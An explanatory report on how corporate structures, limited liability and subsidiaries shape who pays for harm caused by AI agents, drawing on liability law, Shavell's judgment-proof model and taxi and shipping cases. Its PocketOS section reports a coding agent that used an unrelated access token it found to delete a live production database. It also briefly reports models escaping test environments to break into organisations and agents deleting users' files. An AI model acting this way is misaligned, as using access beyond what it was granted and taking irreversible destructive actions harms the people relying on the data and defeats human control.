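# Corporate structures and accountability for harms caused by AI agents

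## Who can be made to answer for what an AI agent does

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or making payments, with little human direction at each step. When an agent causes harm, the injured person needs someone to claim against. There are usually several candidates, including the company that trained the model, the one that built a product around it, and those that sold or used the product. The ownership and contracts between these companies largely determine which of them is liable and whether that company has any money. The liable company may neither control the agent nor earn much from it.

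Many agents do ordinary office work. A client alert on US law from the law firm Baker McKenzie gives as examples an agent that responds to customer complaints and issues refunds by itself, and one that schedules job interviews and evaluates the candidates. A chatbot that only produces text raises mostly questions about content, but an agent that can spend money or enter other people's computer systems also raises questions about conduct, which involve the law of contract, computer access, agency (acting on another's behalf) and tort (civil wrongs).

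### The companies in the supply chain

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes a market in which model developers supply agent builders. Some builders sell agents as standalone services, and others add them to software they already sell. Most builders get their models from outside or adapt open-source ones. *Developer* can therefore mean the company that built the model or the one that built the agent, and these are often different companies.

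Companies further down the supply chain may not have built any part of the agent. A reseller sells another company's agent, often under its own brand or built into its own product. An online marketplace is a platform intermediary, which means that it connects buyers with sellers, takes a fee, and says it is not the seller. The deployer is the person or company that puts the agent to use in its own affairs or business, and the user is whoever gives the agent a task, often one of the deployer's employees. A cloud company may host the agent, or the data the agent works on, without being part of the supply chain.

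One company can hold several of these positions. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models and sells Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on them. By contrast, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes agents whose base model comes from one company, further training from a second and data from a third.

Victims also differ in how much choice they had about the risk. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who does not know that doctors are using AI. Unlike the driver, who accepted some of the risk, the patient had no chance to refuse it.

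### Why a claim must reach a person or a company

Nobody can sue an AI agent itself. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that an AI system is property under current law, with no rights or duties and therefore no liability. The paper compares it to an animal that injures someone, where the victim sues the owner or keeper. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes that deny AI legal personhood. An agent also owns nothing. It may hold the password to a bank account, but the money belongs to somebody else.

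Mukherjee and Chang worry that the people behind an agent can avoid responsibility by pointing to its autonomy. A user can argue that the instruction was too general to have caused the harm, and a developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Herbosch thinks scholars exaggerate the difficulty of proving causation, since courts have long dealt with uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases, where it is often unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient. Legislators have started to restrict such arguments, and California now bars the defence that the AI acted on its own.

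The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under a senior judge, also concluded in July 2026 that existing English law can deal with harms caused by AI, though its statement does not bind courts. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, wrote that nobody could yet say who was liable after models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations. These positions are closer than they sound, because lawyers broadly agree on which kinds of claim are available, but it is unsettled which company would be liable under each.

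### The routes to liability

Negligence is liability for carelessness. The claimant must show that a company owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused the loss. A developer might have tested too little, for example, or a deployer might have given the agent passwords it did not need. Gabison and Xian point to two forms of negligence from the law on hiring people: choosing an agent without reasonable checks, and failing to supervise it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that the law professor Ryan Calo thinks US courts are unlikely to impose liability without fault on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove fault in a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard while the industry is still working out what reasonable practice is. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that courts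 do not always need to understand the software to find fault. If an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, she said, a court can infer fault from that alone. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports the taskforce's view that, under English law, a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

Under strict product liability, a claimant has to show that a product had a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. In the United States, Gabison and Xian note, the claimant can sue any company in the supply chain. That makes strict liability the most useful route for a victim facing many companies, if an agent counts as a product. The American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an influential summary of US case law, defines products mainly as tangible goods. Software has features of both a product and a service, and Gabison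 and Xian think agents move closer to services, and so to negligence, as they become more autonomous. The kind of defect also matters, because for a design defect courts often ask whether a better design was available, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless. Herbosch therefore proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In the European Union, a directive taking effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim for harm from defective commercial software.

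An employer answers for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself was careful. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and similar rules cover other people who act on a principal's behalf. Baker McKenzie expects US courts to apply these principles to AI agents by asking what permissions, credentials and instructions the company gave. A company can avoid liability if the helper is treated as an independent contractor, because a hirer generally does not answer for a contractor's wrongs. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the English taskforce rejects the analogy altogether, on the ground that one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI is not a person. An English company still answers for an employee who uses an AI tool negligently, and for breach of a duty that it cannot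 hand to anyone else, such as a hospital's duty to its patients. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives the taskforce's example of a hospital trust whose diagnostic tool has a defect. The trust must compensate the patient and can then seek a contribution from the developer.

Contract law gives a claim to someone who was promised something and did not get it. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin expect contracts to be the most important framework in most commercial disputes about AI. An agent can also commit its deployer to new contracts. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an "electronic agent" made it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. But a contract generally binds only its parties. A customer who bought from a reseller has a contract with the reseller, but usually not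 with the company that wrote the software.

### Limited liability

Under all four routes, liability falls on a particular company and by default does not extend to its owners. This rule, called limited liability, means that owners can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. An owner can itself be a company, so a parent company that puts $1 million into a subsidiary normally risks only that $1 million, however much harm the subsidiary does.

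Roman law faced a similar question about slaves, who could run a business but had no legal personality. Mukherjee and Chang recount that a master could give a slave a fund to manage, called the *peculium*. A creditor could recover the whole debt from the master if the master had ordered the transaction, but only up to the value of the fund if the slave had been managing the fund alone.

The law distinguishes between ordering wrongful conduct and merely owning the business. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes creating companies to represent AI agents, points out that a company does not protect people from liability if they directly instruct wrongful conduct or negligently create a harmful AI system. A parent company can be liable for its own negligence, but the victim must prove what the parent itself did, usually from documents that only the parent holds. Courts can also set limited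 liability aside altogether, though they do so sparingly.

### Who controls, who profits, who pays

If a small firm writes its own agent, runs it and sells the results, the firm controls the agent, profits from it and pays when it goes wrong. In a longer supply chain, three different companies can have those roles.

Control means the practical power to change, restrict or stop the agent. It lies partly in the model and partly in access controls such as passwords and permissions, so several companies may share it. Profit goes to whoever collects the sale price, subscription, licence fee or commission, and a subsidiary can pass its earnings up to its parent. The duty to pay falls on whichever company a court holds liable or a contract names, and claimants can collect only as much as that company's assets and insurance cover.

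Unlike most of the routes above, which depend on fault, a defect or a promise, a claim for unjust enrichment depends on who profited. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites legal scholars who want courts to strip AI developers of profits they made unjustly at other people's expense. The amount recovered would be based on the developer's gain rather than the victim's loss, so it could fall far short of the harm when an agent sold for a few dollars a month destroys much more than it earned.

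### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, described how the company lost its live database on a Friday afternoon in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the loss to April 24, 2026. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test copy of the system when it hit a mismatch in login credentials. It searched for another credential, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The command deleted the storage volume that held the live database. The deletion required no confirmation and took nine seconds.

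The backups Crane could see were in the same volume. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars whose bookings were missing. Crane spent the day helping rental businesses rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane about the command but not about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, though the process for creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". This disagreement would matter a good deal in a lawsuit because it bears on how far PocketOS contributed to its own loss. Railway recovered the data.

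| Company | What it controlled | What it earned | What it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model | Fees for use of the model | No admission in either account; Crane left the model's share of the blame for a later post |
| Cursor | The agent's standing instructions and the guardrails that Cursor advertised | Fees from PocketOS | No admission in either account |
| Railway | The deletion command, the powers of each token, the backups | Hosting fees from PocketOS | That the command ran at once with no undo, and that the choice of token was unclear; it added a 48-hour delay to deletions |
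| PocketOS | The choice of agent, its own project rules, the file that held the token | Subscriptions from rental businesses | That it had stored the token, though Crane says it did not know the token's powers |

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* says Railway's post appeared "to admit some culpability". Admitting some culpability is not the same as accepting liability, and neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions compensation, though Crane had contacted lawyers. The harm fell first on PocketOS and the rental businesses, even though the rental businesses had chosen neither the agent nor the host. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane called this a confession, but an agent, unlike a human employee, cannot be sued.

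### A parent, a subsidiary and 40,000 households

The PocketOS companies were independent businesses, and the data was recovered. Suppose instead that a parent company owns an agent that manages files on home computers and licenses it to a subsidiary with $1 million in assets. The subsidiary supplies the agent to a reseller, which sells it to the public through an online marketplace. The agent then permanently erases the files of 40,000 households. Each household loses $500, for a total of $20 million.

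The companies and sums are invented, but agents have deleted people's files. Wright (2026), in *Developers Claim OpenAI's New AI Model is Going Rogue and Deleting Files*, collected complaints from several users of GPT-5.6, one of whom said the model had deleted an entire production database. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

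In the example, the parent has most of the control, since it owns the agent and can change it or withdraw the licence. The parent receives the licence fees, and the reseller and the marketplace each keep a share of the price. The households have a contract with the reseller and may never have heard of the parent. If a court holds only the subsidiary liable, its $1 million comes to $25 per household, before legal costs.

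That assumes the households can win. Many American courts restrict negligence and product claims for purely financial loss, and they have not settled whether erased files count as damaged property. Even a household with a sound claim for the full $500 would be $475 short.

The parent may have had ordinary reasons for building this chain. Companies put new products into subsidiaries to bring in outside investors, to keep separate accounts, or to stop one failure from sinking an established business. Resellers know their local customers, and marketplaces handle search and payment. Some legal rules, above all those against fraud, do depend on motive. But the households recover the same $25 whether the parent built the chain to reach customers or to avoid paying damages, so a rule based only on motive will miss many cases in which victims go unpaid.

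## Why a company that cannot pay takes too little care

The $475 that each household cannot collect also affects how careful the subsidiary is before anything goes wrong. A company with $1 million loses that $1 million whether its agent does $1 million of damage or $20 million, so it has no financial reason to prevent the other $19 million. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court would award. Much of the later work on these companies starts from the model in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986).

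### Shavell's model

Suppose that a firm has assets A and that its business could cause harm H. A precaution costs c per year and lowers the yearly probability of the harm by d. On average the precaution prevents d × H of harm each year, so society gains from it whenever

d × H ≥ c.

Under strict liability, a firm that could pay in full would make the same calculation. But no court can collect more than A. A firm that cares only about its own average profit therefore takes the precaution only when

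d × min(A, H) ≥ c,

where min(A, H) is the smaller of its assets and the harm.

This version is simplified. In Shavell's, the firm can choose any amount of care, and each additional dollar spent on care prevents less harm than the one before. Society does best if the firm keeps spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size). A judgment-proof firm stops sooner, when the last dollar reduces its own expected payments by one dollar, because it can't pay more than it has. Care therefore rises with assets, and a firm with very few assets takes none.

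In the running example, suppose the subsidiary could delay large deletions and have staff review them. This would cost $150,000 a year and cut the yearly probability of the mass erasure from 2% to 1%. The precaution is worth $200,000 a year to society (1% of $20 million), which is more than it costs, but only $10,000 to the subsidiary (1% of the $1 million it has to lose). The subsidiary would need at least $15 million to lose before the precaution was worth its cost, so even a firm with $14 million, which most customers would consider financially sound, would skip it. Without the precaution, the expected loss is $400,000 a year, of which the subsidiary bears $20,000 and the households bear $380,000.

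None of this requires bad faith. A manager who turns down the precaution has done the sums correctly for the subsidiary's owner.

The subsidiary may also run an agent whose costs to society exceed its benefits. Even with the precaution, the agent costs society $350,000 a year ($150,000 for care and $200,000 in expected harm), so it is worth running only if its benefits exceed that amount. But the subsidiary expects to pay only $20,000 a year in damages, so it will run the agent whenever its profit before damages is more than $20,000. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because the utility can lose only its $100 million.

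Unlike Shavell's victims, who are strangers to the firm, the households are customers, and customers can sometimes buy safety. The precaution costs $3.75 per household and saves each of the 40,000 households $5 a year in expected losses. A household that understood this would pay the extra $3.75. But someone buying through an online marketplace has no way to check how a company two steps up the supply chain handles deletions, and a seller who skips the precaution can charge less.

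Insurance could supply the missing money, but the subsidiary has little reason to buy it. If the premium equals the expected loss, $20 million of cover costs $400,000 a year, and $380,000 of that pays for losses that the subsidiary would otherwise leave with the households. In Shavell's model, a firm that is indifferent to risk buys no cover, and a firm that dislikes risk buys it only if its assets exceed a certain level. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, give reasons to think that a parent company is close to indifferent. It may be large compared with the possible loss, it often has other businesses with unrelated risks, and its shareholders can spread their money across many companies. An underwriter at Aetna told them in 1990 that Aetna's standard business policies had limits of roughly $300,000 to $1 million per accident, and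 that only a tenth of firms carried extra cover.

If the subsidiary did insure fully, its level of care would depend on whether the insurer could check that the precaution was in place. If the insurer could check, it could halve the premium to $200,000 when the precaution was in place, and the subsidiary would then take care. If the insurer could not check, the subsidiary would have even less reason to take care than before, because it would no longer risk its own $1 million. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found the same two outcomes when the law requires firms to insure.

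### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a firm that took reasonable care owes nothing even if the harm happens. If courts treat the $150,000 precaution as reasonable care, taking it removes the firm's entire 2% chance of having to pay, whereas under strict liability it removes only half of that chance. The firm therefore takes the precaution once 2% of its assets reaches $150,000, which requires assets of $7.5 million instead of $15 million. Shavell concludes that the judgment-proof problem is less serious under negligence. The subsidiary, with $1 million, skips the precaution under either rule.

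More care does not always leave the victims better off, as the example shows if the subsidiary's assets are varied:

| Firm's assets | Strict liability: precaution taken? | Expected yearly loss left on households | Negligence: precaution taken? | Expected yearly loss left on households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | No | $380,000 | No | $380,000 |
| $10 million | No | $200,000 | Yes | $200,000 |
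| $20 million | Yes | $0 | Yes | $200,000 |

With $10 million at stake, a negligence rule halves the number of accidents, but the saving goes to the firm. The households gain nothing on average, because a careful firm pays them nothing for the accidents that remain.

The advantage of negligence also depends on how courts treat causation. In principle, a careless firm owes damages only for harm that proper care would have prevented. In the example, half of the erasures would have happened even with the precaution. If a court could tell which half, a careless firm would expect to pay in only 1% of years, and the threshold would go back up to $15 million. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, dispute the view that insolvency does less damage under negligence. While reasonable practice for AI agents remains unsettled, a firm also cannot be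 sure its precautions will satisfy a court, so its $150,000 buys less protection from liability.

### When care comes out of the same assets

The example so far assumes that the firm has the same $1 million to lose however much it spends on care. Shavell made this assumption for simplicity and thought it made little difference. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard 1990) dropped the assumption and found that a firm facing possible bankruptcy might take either too much care or too little.

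Precautions effectively cost less for a firm that an accident would bankrupt. If the accident happens, the victims take everything the firm has left, so the firm would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway. In the running example, this discount is tiny. Even with the precaution, the firm has a 1% chance of losing everything each year, so the $150,000 precaution effectively costs it $148,500, and the threshold falls from $15 million to $14.85 million.

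The discount grows as accidents become more likely. Suppose a much worse agent has a 50% yearly chance of causing the $20 million loss, and a $2.1 million precaution would cut the chance to 40%. The precaution prevents only $2 million of expected harm, so it isn't worth buying. But a firm with $15 million would buy it, partly with money that would otherwise have gone to victims. With the precaution, the firm has a 60% chance of keeping $12.9 million, an average of $7.74 million. Without it, the firm has a 50% chance of keeping $15 million, an average of $7.5 million. Beard also found that neither a firm's care nor its victims' welfare necessarily improves as the firm gets richer.

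*On the Judgment Proof Problem* reverses Shavell's ranking of the two liability rules, finding that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money. This can happen partly because a firm gains nothing by exceeding the legal standard under negligence, while a strictly liable firm that buys care at a discount may go beyond it. The reversal does not appear in the running example, where negligence still has a much lower threshold.

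van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, think Beard's result depends on poor financial management. Owners who know that an accident could bankrupt their firm have no reason to leave spare cash in it, and will pay the cash out to themselves as dividends. A dollar spent on care is then a dollar that the owners could have had in their own hands, and the discount disappears. The argument covers firms financed entirely by shareholders. It fits a subsidiary whose parent regularly collects its earnings, so too little care remains the likelier outcome for the company in the example.

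### Evidence from hazardous industries

If only firms with assets can be made to pay for harm, large firms have a reason to move dangerous work into small ones. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this in the United States by studying workplace hazards that cause disease only long after exposure, which gives a small company time to close or empty its accounts before anyone sues. American liability rules changed in the early 1970s, and they used a regression to relate the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980 to the risks of each sector. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, quotes their main estimate, that the incentive to escape liability had produced "roughly a 20 percent increase" in the number of small corporations in the US economy.

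That figure is startling for a hazard concentrated in certain industries. The United States also set up its federal workplace-safety and environmental agencies at the start of the 1970s, so the effect of lawsuits is hard to separate from that of regulation. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that Ringleb and Wiggins do not report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones and how many were independent. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, also found more production by small firms where workers' exposure to hazardous materials created a legal threat, but the two studies share an author.

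Later evidence is less clear. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares pollution releases across American states that adopted strict liability for hazardous waste at different times. Strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe, once the analysis allowed for the possibility that pollution influenced which states adopted it. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, as the theory predicts, but their number did not necessarily grow.

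After the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, Congress raised the federal limits on liability and let states set their own, and most coastal states chose unlimited liability. Brooks found that the major oil companies' share of crude oil shipped by water within the United States then rose from 28.8% in 1989 to 62.2% in 1990, and was 66.7% in 1996. The theory seemed to predict the opposite, and people in the industry had expected the majors to leave American waters to badly run carriers with nothing to lose.

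Brooks argues that a nearly insolvent carrier will be careless, and that an oil company that hires one may still have to pay for the spill. In Brooks's numerical example, hiring the carrier is profitable as long as the oil company's chance of having to cover the carrier's unpaid damages is below 70%. If the damages double, that threshold falls to about 57%. Heavier liability can therefore keep dangerous work inside large companies, if there is a real chance that a court or the public will hold them responsible.

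However, Brooks counted the major oil companies' subsidiaries as part of the majors. He also reports that many of the majors moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries after the law changed, often under unrelated names. Exxon renamed its shipping subsidiary and denied that it was trying to avoid liability. The figures therefore show that oil companies did not hand their cargo to unrelated companies, but they don't show how much money the ships' owners had to pay for any harm. Van ’t Veld and colleagues cite figures showing that companies owning a single ship had 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991, although much of that rise may have come before the new law.

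These studies are good evidence that companies rearrange themselves in response to liability, but weaker evidence of how much they do so. The direction of the change depends on whether the large company can get rid of the risk, and a parent that licenses its AI agent to a subsidiary keeps control of the agent without hiring an outside company.

### Making shareholders pay

Hansmann and Kraakman blame limited liability itself. Ringleb and Wiggins had concluded that lawsuits might be a poor way to control industrial hazards. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that one could just as easily conclude that limited liability should be reconsidered. They would keep it for debts to lenders and suppliers but abolish it for torts. If a company's assets did not cover the damages, its shareholders would owe the rest in proportion to their holdings.

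They illustrate the rule with a hotel company in which a wealthy investor holds 5% of the shares and two hoteliers with little money hold 95%. A fire causes $200 million more damage than the company can pay for. Under joint and several liability, where victims can collect everything from any one shareholder, the investor could owe the full $200 million. Under the proportional rule, the investor owes $10 million. The victims may never collect the other $190 million, so much of the original problem remains. But the proportional rule spares shareholders from investigating how rich the other shareholders are, which would be hopeless in a company whose shares change hands every day.

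In the running example the parent owns the whole subsidiary, so it would owe the remaining $19 million. If the parent has the money to pay that, the full $20 million is at stake, and it would spend the $150,000. Hansmann and Kraakman want the rule to apply to every company. They warn that if it covered only wholly owned subsidiaries, parents would respond by selling perhaps 5% of the shares to the public.

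The main defence of limited liability is that it helps companies raise capital. *A Federalism-Based Rationale for Limited Liability* (Smith 2009) quotes the law professor Stephen Bainbridge, who calls the rule "essential to attracting the enormous amount of investment capital" that industry needed. People who can lose only what they put in can own small pieces of hundreds of companies without watching any of them closely. Limited liability also makes a share worth about the same to a rich buyer as to a poor one, so it is easy to sell. The argument has some force for AI developers, because they need a great deal of capital and their investors have little basis for estimating the worst harm an agent could do.

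Hansmann and Kraakman answer that most businesses can buy liability insurance, and would buy more of it if their owners could be held liable. Some small firms would close because they could neither insure themselves nor find owners willing to take the risk. Hansmann and Kraakman count this as a benefit, because the people these firms injure are in effect subsidizing them. This argument is persuasive for a firm whose expected harm exceeds its value, but less so for a useful firm with a very small chance of a ruinous accident, because nervous investors may demand much more than the expected loss to take that risk. They concede that the overall balance depends on facts that are hard to establish, and claim only that defenders of limited liability should now have to justify it.

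Another objection is that the stock market would undo the reform. Once a disaster became public, shareholders could sell or even give their shares to people who were insolvent or hard to trace. Hansmann and Kraakman credit this point to the economist Susan Woodward and propose fixing the list of liable shareholders early. Liability would attach when victims filed their claims, when managers learned that claims were very likely, or when the company dissolved without a successor, whichever came first.

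This stops owners from rushing to sell after the accident, but not from selling years before it. Suppose the subsidiary had a million publicly traded shares. An owner whom a court could reach would expect to lose 38 cents a year on each share from damages that the company could not pay. An owner with no other assets, or with assets in a country that does not enforce American judgments, would lose nothing extra and so could pay more for the shares. Over time, people who could not be made to pay damages would tend to buy up the shares of the most dangerous companies, and managers would again have little reason to spend money on care.

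The objection is strong for companies with many small shareholders. It is weaker for a wholly owned subsidiary, since a parent that sold the subsidiary to a penniless buyer would give up its control and its profits. A parent that could keep both through a licence would lose less by selling.

### Whether the largest developers are judgment-proof

A large AI developer has far more than $15 million, so it would take the precaution in the running example. In Shavell's model, though, the incentive to take care depends on the ratio of assets to harm. A developer worth $100 billion whose agents could do $2 trillion of damage is in the same position as the subsidiary. It would bear a twentieth of the loss, so it would take a precaution only if that reduced expected harm by at least twenty times the precaution's cost.

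Ordinary accidents would not come close to using up $100 billion. At $500 per household, an agent would have to erase the files of 200 million households. The argument applies to rarer events, such as mass deaths or a long failure of power grids or payment systems. Many customers run copies of the same model, so a single flaw could cause damage in many places at once, and the claims would arrive together.

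Other industries have already produced claims larger than big companies could pay. Hansmann and Kraakman report that asbestos claims bankrupted eleven major companies between 1982 and 1991. One of them, Johns-Manville, put most of its value into a $1.7 billion fund for victims. The fund ran out after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims, with an estimated $6 billion still owed. Hansmann and Kraakman add that counting bankruptcies understates the problem. If a company with $3 billion causes $10 billion of harm, the victims may settle for $2.5 billion because a trial could not bring them more than $3 billion, and the company avoids bankruptcy.

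A developer's owners may stand to lose far more than its victims could collect. Much of a developer's market value consists of expected future profits. A catastrophe could wipe these out, which gives the owners a strong reason to take care, but it would also leave much less for a court to distribute. The risk to the developer's reputation is another reason for care. Brooks cites an estimate by the insurer Lloyd's of London that Exxon spent $2 billion protecting its image after the Valdez spill. So a large developer probably takes more care than its liability for damages alone would suggest, but its victims could still go mostly unpaid.

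The usual remedies are also weaker at this scale. Making a parent pay for its subsidiary does not help when the parent cannot pay either, and Hansmann and Kraakman accept that some risks of public companies may be impossible to insure fully at any price. Their shareholder rule would bring in more money, to the extent that courts could collect it. Safety regulation can require a precaution regardless of how much the company owns. But as Shavell notes, its effectiveness is limited by how well the regulator knows what to require, and a company that follows the rules still does not pay for the harm it causes.

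## Shell companies and subsidiaries

In the running example, the parent keeps the software, the brand and the cash. The subsidiary signs the contract with the reseller, employs the support staff and runs the service day to day, so it is the first to face a claim about the service.

The licence then moves the subsidiary's earnings to the parent. Suppose the reseller pays the subsidiary $3 million a year, or $75 for each of the 40,000 households. The subsidiary spends $400,000 on staff and servers, pays the parent a $2.6 million licence fee, and breaks even. After ten years the parent has collected $26 million, more than the $20 million loss, and the subsidiary still has the $1 million it started with.

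A parent company can take money out of a subsidiary as licence fees or as dividends. Company law restricts dividends that leave a company unable to pay its debts, and creditors can sometimes recover them. A licence fee is an ordinary business expense, so to challenge it, creditors would usually have to show that the parent charged too much, which is hard for a new product with no established price.

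The parent can also divide the risk by replacing the one subsidiary with twenty, each with $50,000 and 2,000 households. Suppose a fault erases the files of one subsidiary's customers, who together lose $1 million. The original subsidiary could have paid that in full, but the smaller one can pay only $25 per household. Splitting helps the parent less if every copy of the agent receives the same faulty update, because all twenty subsidiaries then fail together and the households share the same $1 million they would have shared under the original subsidiary.

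A shell company exists legally but has few assets or operations of its own. The original subsidiary has staff and customers, so it is not quite a shell, but the twenty small subsidiaries would be close to shells if a single team ran them all.

Large chemical groups seem to put their most polluting work in subsidiaries. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes research by Lee and Bansal on 7,400 American businesses belonging to the 67 largest US-based chemical manufacturing groups. "Hide" is a strong word, because a factory pollutes more than a head office however a group arranges its companies. The pattern alone does not prove that the groups were avoiding liability.

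### Two cabs to a company

New York's taxi owners left clearer evidence of their motives. In *Teller v Clear Service Co* (1958), the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, considered the case of a 39-year-old woman whose pelvis a cab had broken in several places. The Ackerman family held 300 cabs through 150 companies, all with the same officers. The company that owned this cab offered her $3,500. Its representatives explained that it had only two cabs, worth $2,300 each, and a bond covering $5,000 per victim. The city had frozen the number of taxi licences, known as medallions, in 1937, and by 1958 each was worth about $17,000, but no law allowed her to seize them.

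The judge, Saul Street, collected figures for the whole city. In 1937 there were 380 companies that owned 8,424 cabs, or about 22 each. By 1958 there were 2,120 companies that owned 6,816 cabs, or about three each. Street accepted that lower tax rates on small profits might explain some of the splitting, but thought the main motive was to avoid paying damages. It was too early in the case to decide whether the Ackermans were personally liable, so the ruling only gave the woman priority for a trial.

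The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, considered the same device in *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966). A cab owned by the Seon Cab Corporation had hit and severely injured John Walkovszky. Seon had two cabs and apparently carried only the minimum insurance of $10,000 on each. Walkovszky alleged that William Carlton held shares in Seon and nine other companies with two cabs each, and that the ten operated as one business, sharing financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garages. He sued all ten companies and sought to hold Carlton personally liable, arguing that splitting up the fleet defrauded anyone a cab might injure.

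Lawyers call this piercing the corporate veil, which means making a company's owners pay its debts despite limited liability. The court voted five to two against doing so on the facts alleged. Judge Fuld wrote that the law allows people to form a company specifically to escape personal liability. They could not lose that protection just because the company had few assets and only the minimum insurance, since thousands of drivers who each owned a single cab through a similarly insured company would then become personally liable too. If the $10,000 minimum was too low to protect the public, he reasoned, the legislature should raise it. The court also held that owning ten such companies instead of one was not fraud, since Walkovszky's injuries were the same either way.

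The court left several other claims open. Fuld distinguished between a company that is a fragment of a larger business and one that is a front for its owner. In an earlier case, four companies owned taxis that carried the name of an affiliated company, Terminal, which serviced, inspected, repaired and dispatched them. The courts held Terminal liable for an accident even though it owned no shares in the four companies. By the same reasoning, Carlton's ten companies might have to pay each other's debts. To hold Carlton personally liable, Walkovszky would have to show that Carlton was actually doing business as an individual, for example that he moved personal money in and out of the companies at will. If Walkovszky won against Seon but could not collect, another lawsuit could recover any dividends that the owners had wrongly paid themselves.

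Reaching the assets of all ten companies might not have brought victims much money. At the prices in *Teller*, the twenty cabs were worth $46,000, and they were apparently mortgaged. The twenty medallions would have been worth about $340,000, but victims still could not have seized them.

Judge Keating, dissenting, wrote that the owners had deliberately given these companies too little capital and drained their income. He would have held active shareholders liable if a company serving the public had too little capital to meet liabilities "certain to arise in the ordinary course" of its business. Owners would not have been liable under this rule if their companies could not afford more insurance or suffered an extraordinary and unexpected loss.

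The decision that lawyers remember for protecting Carlton did not end the claim against him. Walkovszky rewrote the complaint to allege that Carlton and the other owners were running the fleet as individuals. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1968), the New York Appellate Division allowed the new version to proceed, although one judge thought its allegations too vague.

Shipowners use the same structure on a larger scale. A group registers each ship to a different company, while a separate management company hires the crews and runs the fleet. If one ship causes a disaster, claimants cannot easily recover money from the companies that own the others.

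The owner of a single ship has an asset that may be worth tens of millions of dollars. Unless the ship has sunk, claimants can often have a court detain it in port and sell it. The subsidiary in the running example has much less to seize. Its most valuable asset is its licence to use the agent, which is worth little to creditors if the parent can cancel it. Like the medallion, the licence is essential to the business, but victims cannot sell it.

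### When courts pierce the veil

The wording of the test varies between American states, but most courts ask whether the owner controlled the company so completely that it had no real existence of its own, and whether the owner used that control to commit fraud or a comparable wrong. Mixed bank accounts, missing records and undocumented transfers can help show control. Claimants usually find it harder to prove the fraud or other wrong. English courts pierce the veil only in very limited circumstances.

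Courts count thin capital towards piercing the corporate veil, but it is rarely enough by itself. One reason is Fuld's point about the single-cab drivers. Most new businesses have little money, and a rule that caught the Ackermans would also catch many people who were not trying to avoid anything. Courts also have no obvious way to decide how much capital is enough, especially for a new technology whose worst accident has not happened yet. California's courts have gone further than New York's. In a case Keating cited, about a child who drowned in a public swimming pool, California's highest court treated inadequate capital as enough if the owner also took an active part in running the company.

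Even Keating's rule might not help the 40,000 households. In the running example, the mass erasure has a 2% chance of happening each year, so it is far from certain to arise in the ordinary course of business. The subsidiary's $1 million would cover most everyday complaints. A court could reasonably call that adequate capital for the business and treat the erasure as an extraordinary loss.

Later studies of how often courts pierce the corporate veil build on Thompson (1991), *Piercing the Corporate Veil*. According to a law firm's guide, FBT Gibbons' *Alter Ego Piercing the Mists of Metaphor*, Thompson found that courts pierced the veil in 40.18% of about 1,600 reported decisions up to 1985. The figure covers only disputes that someone thought worth pursuing to a reported decision, so it doesn't show how often owners of insolvent companies end up paying. Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen (2015),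 in *If the Veil Doesn’t Fit*, note that piercing rates have fallen since Thompson's study, but they found no sign that the Great Recession had changed courts' attitudes.

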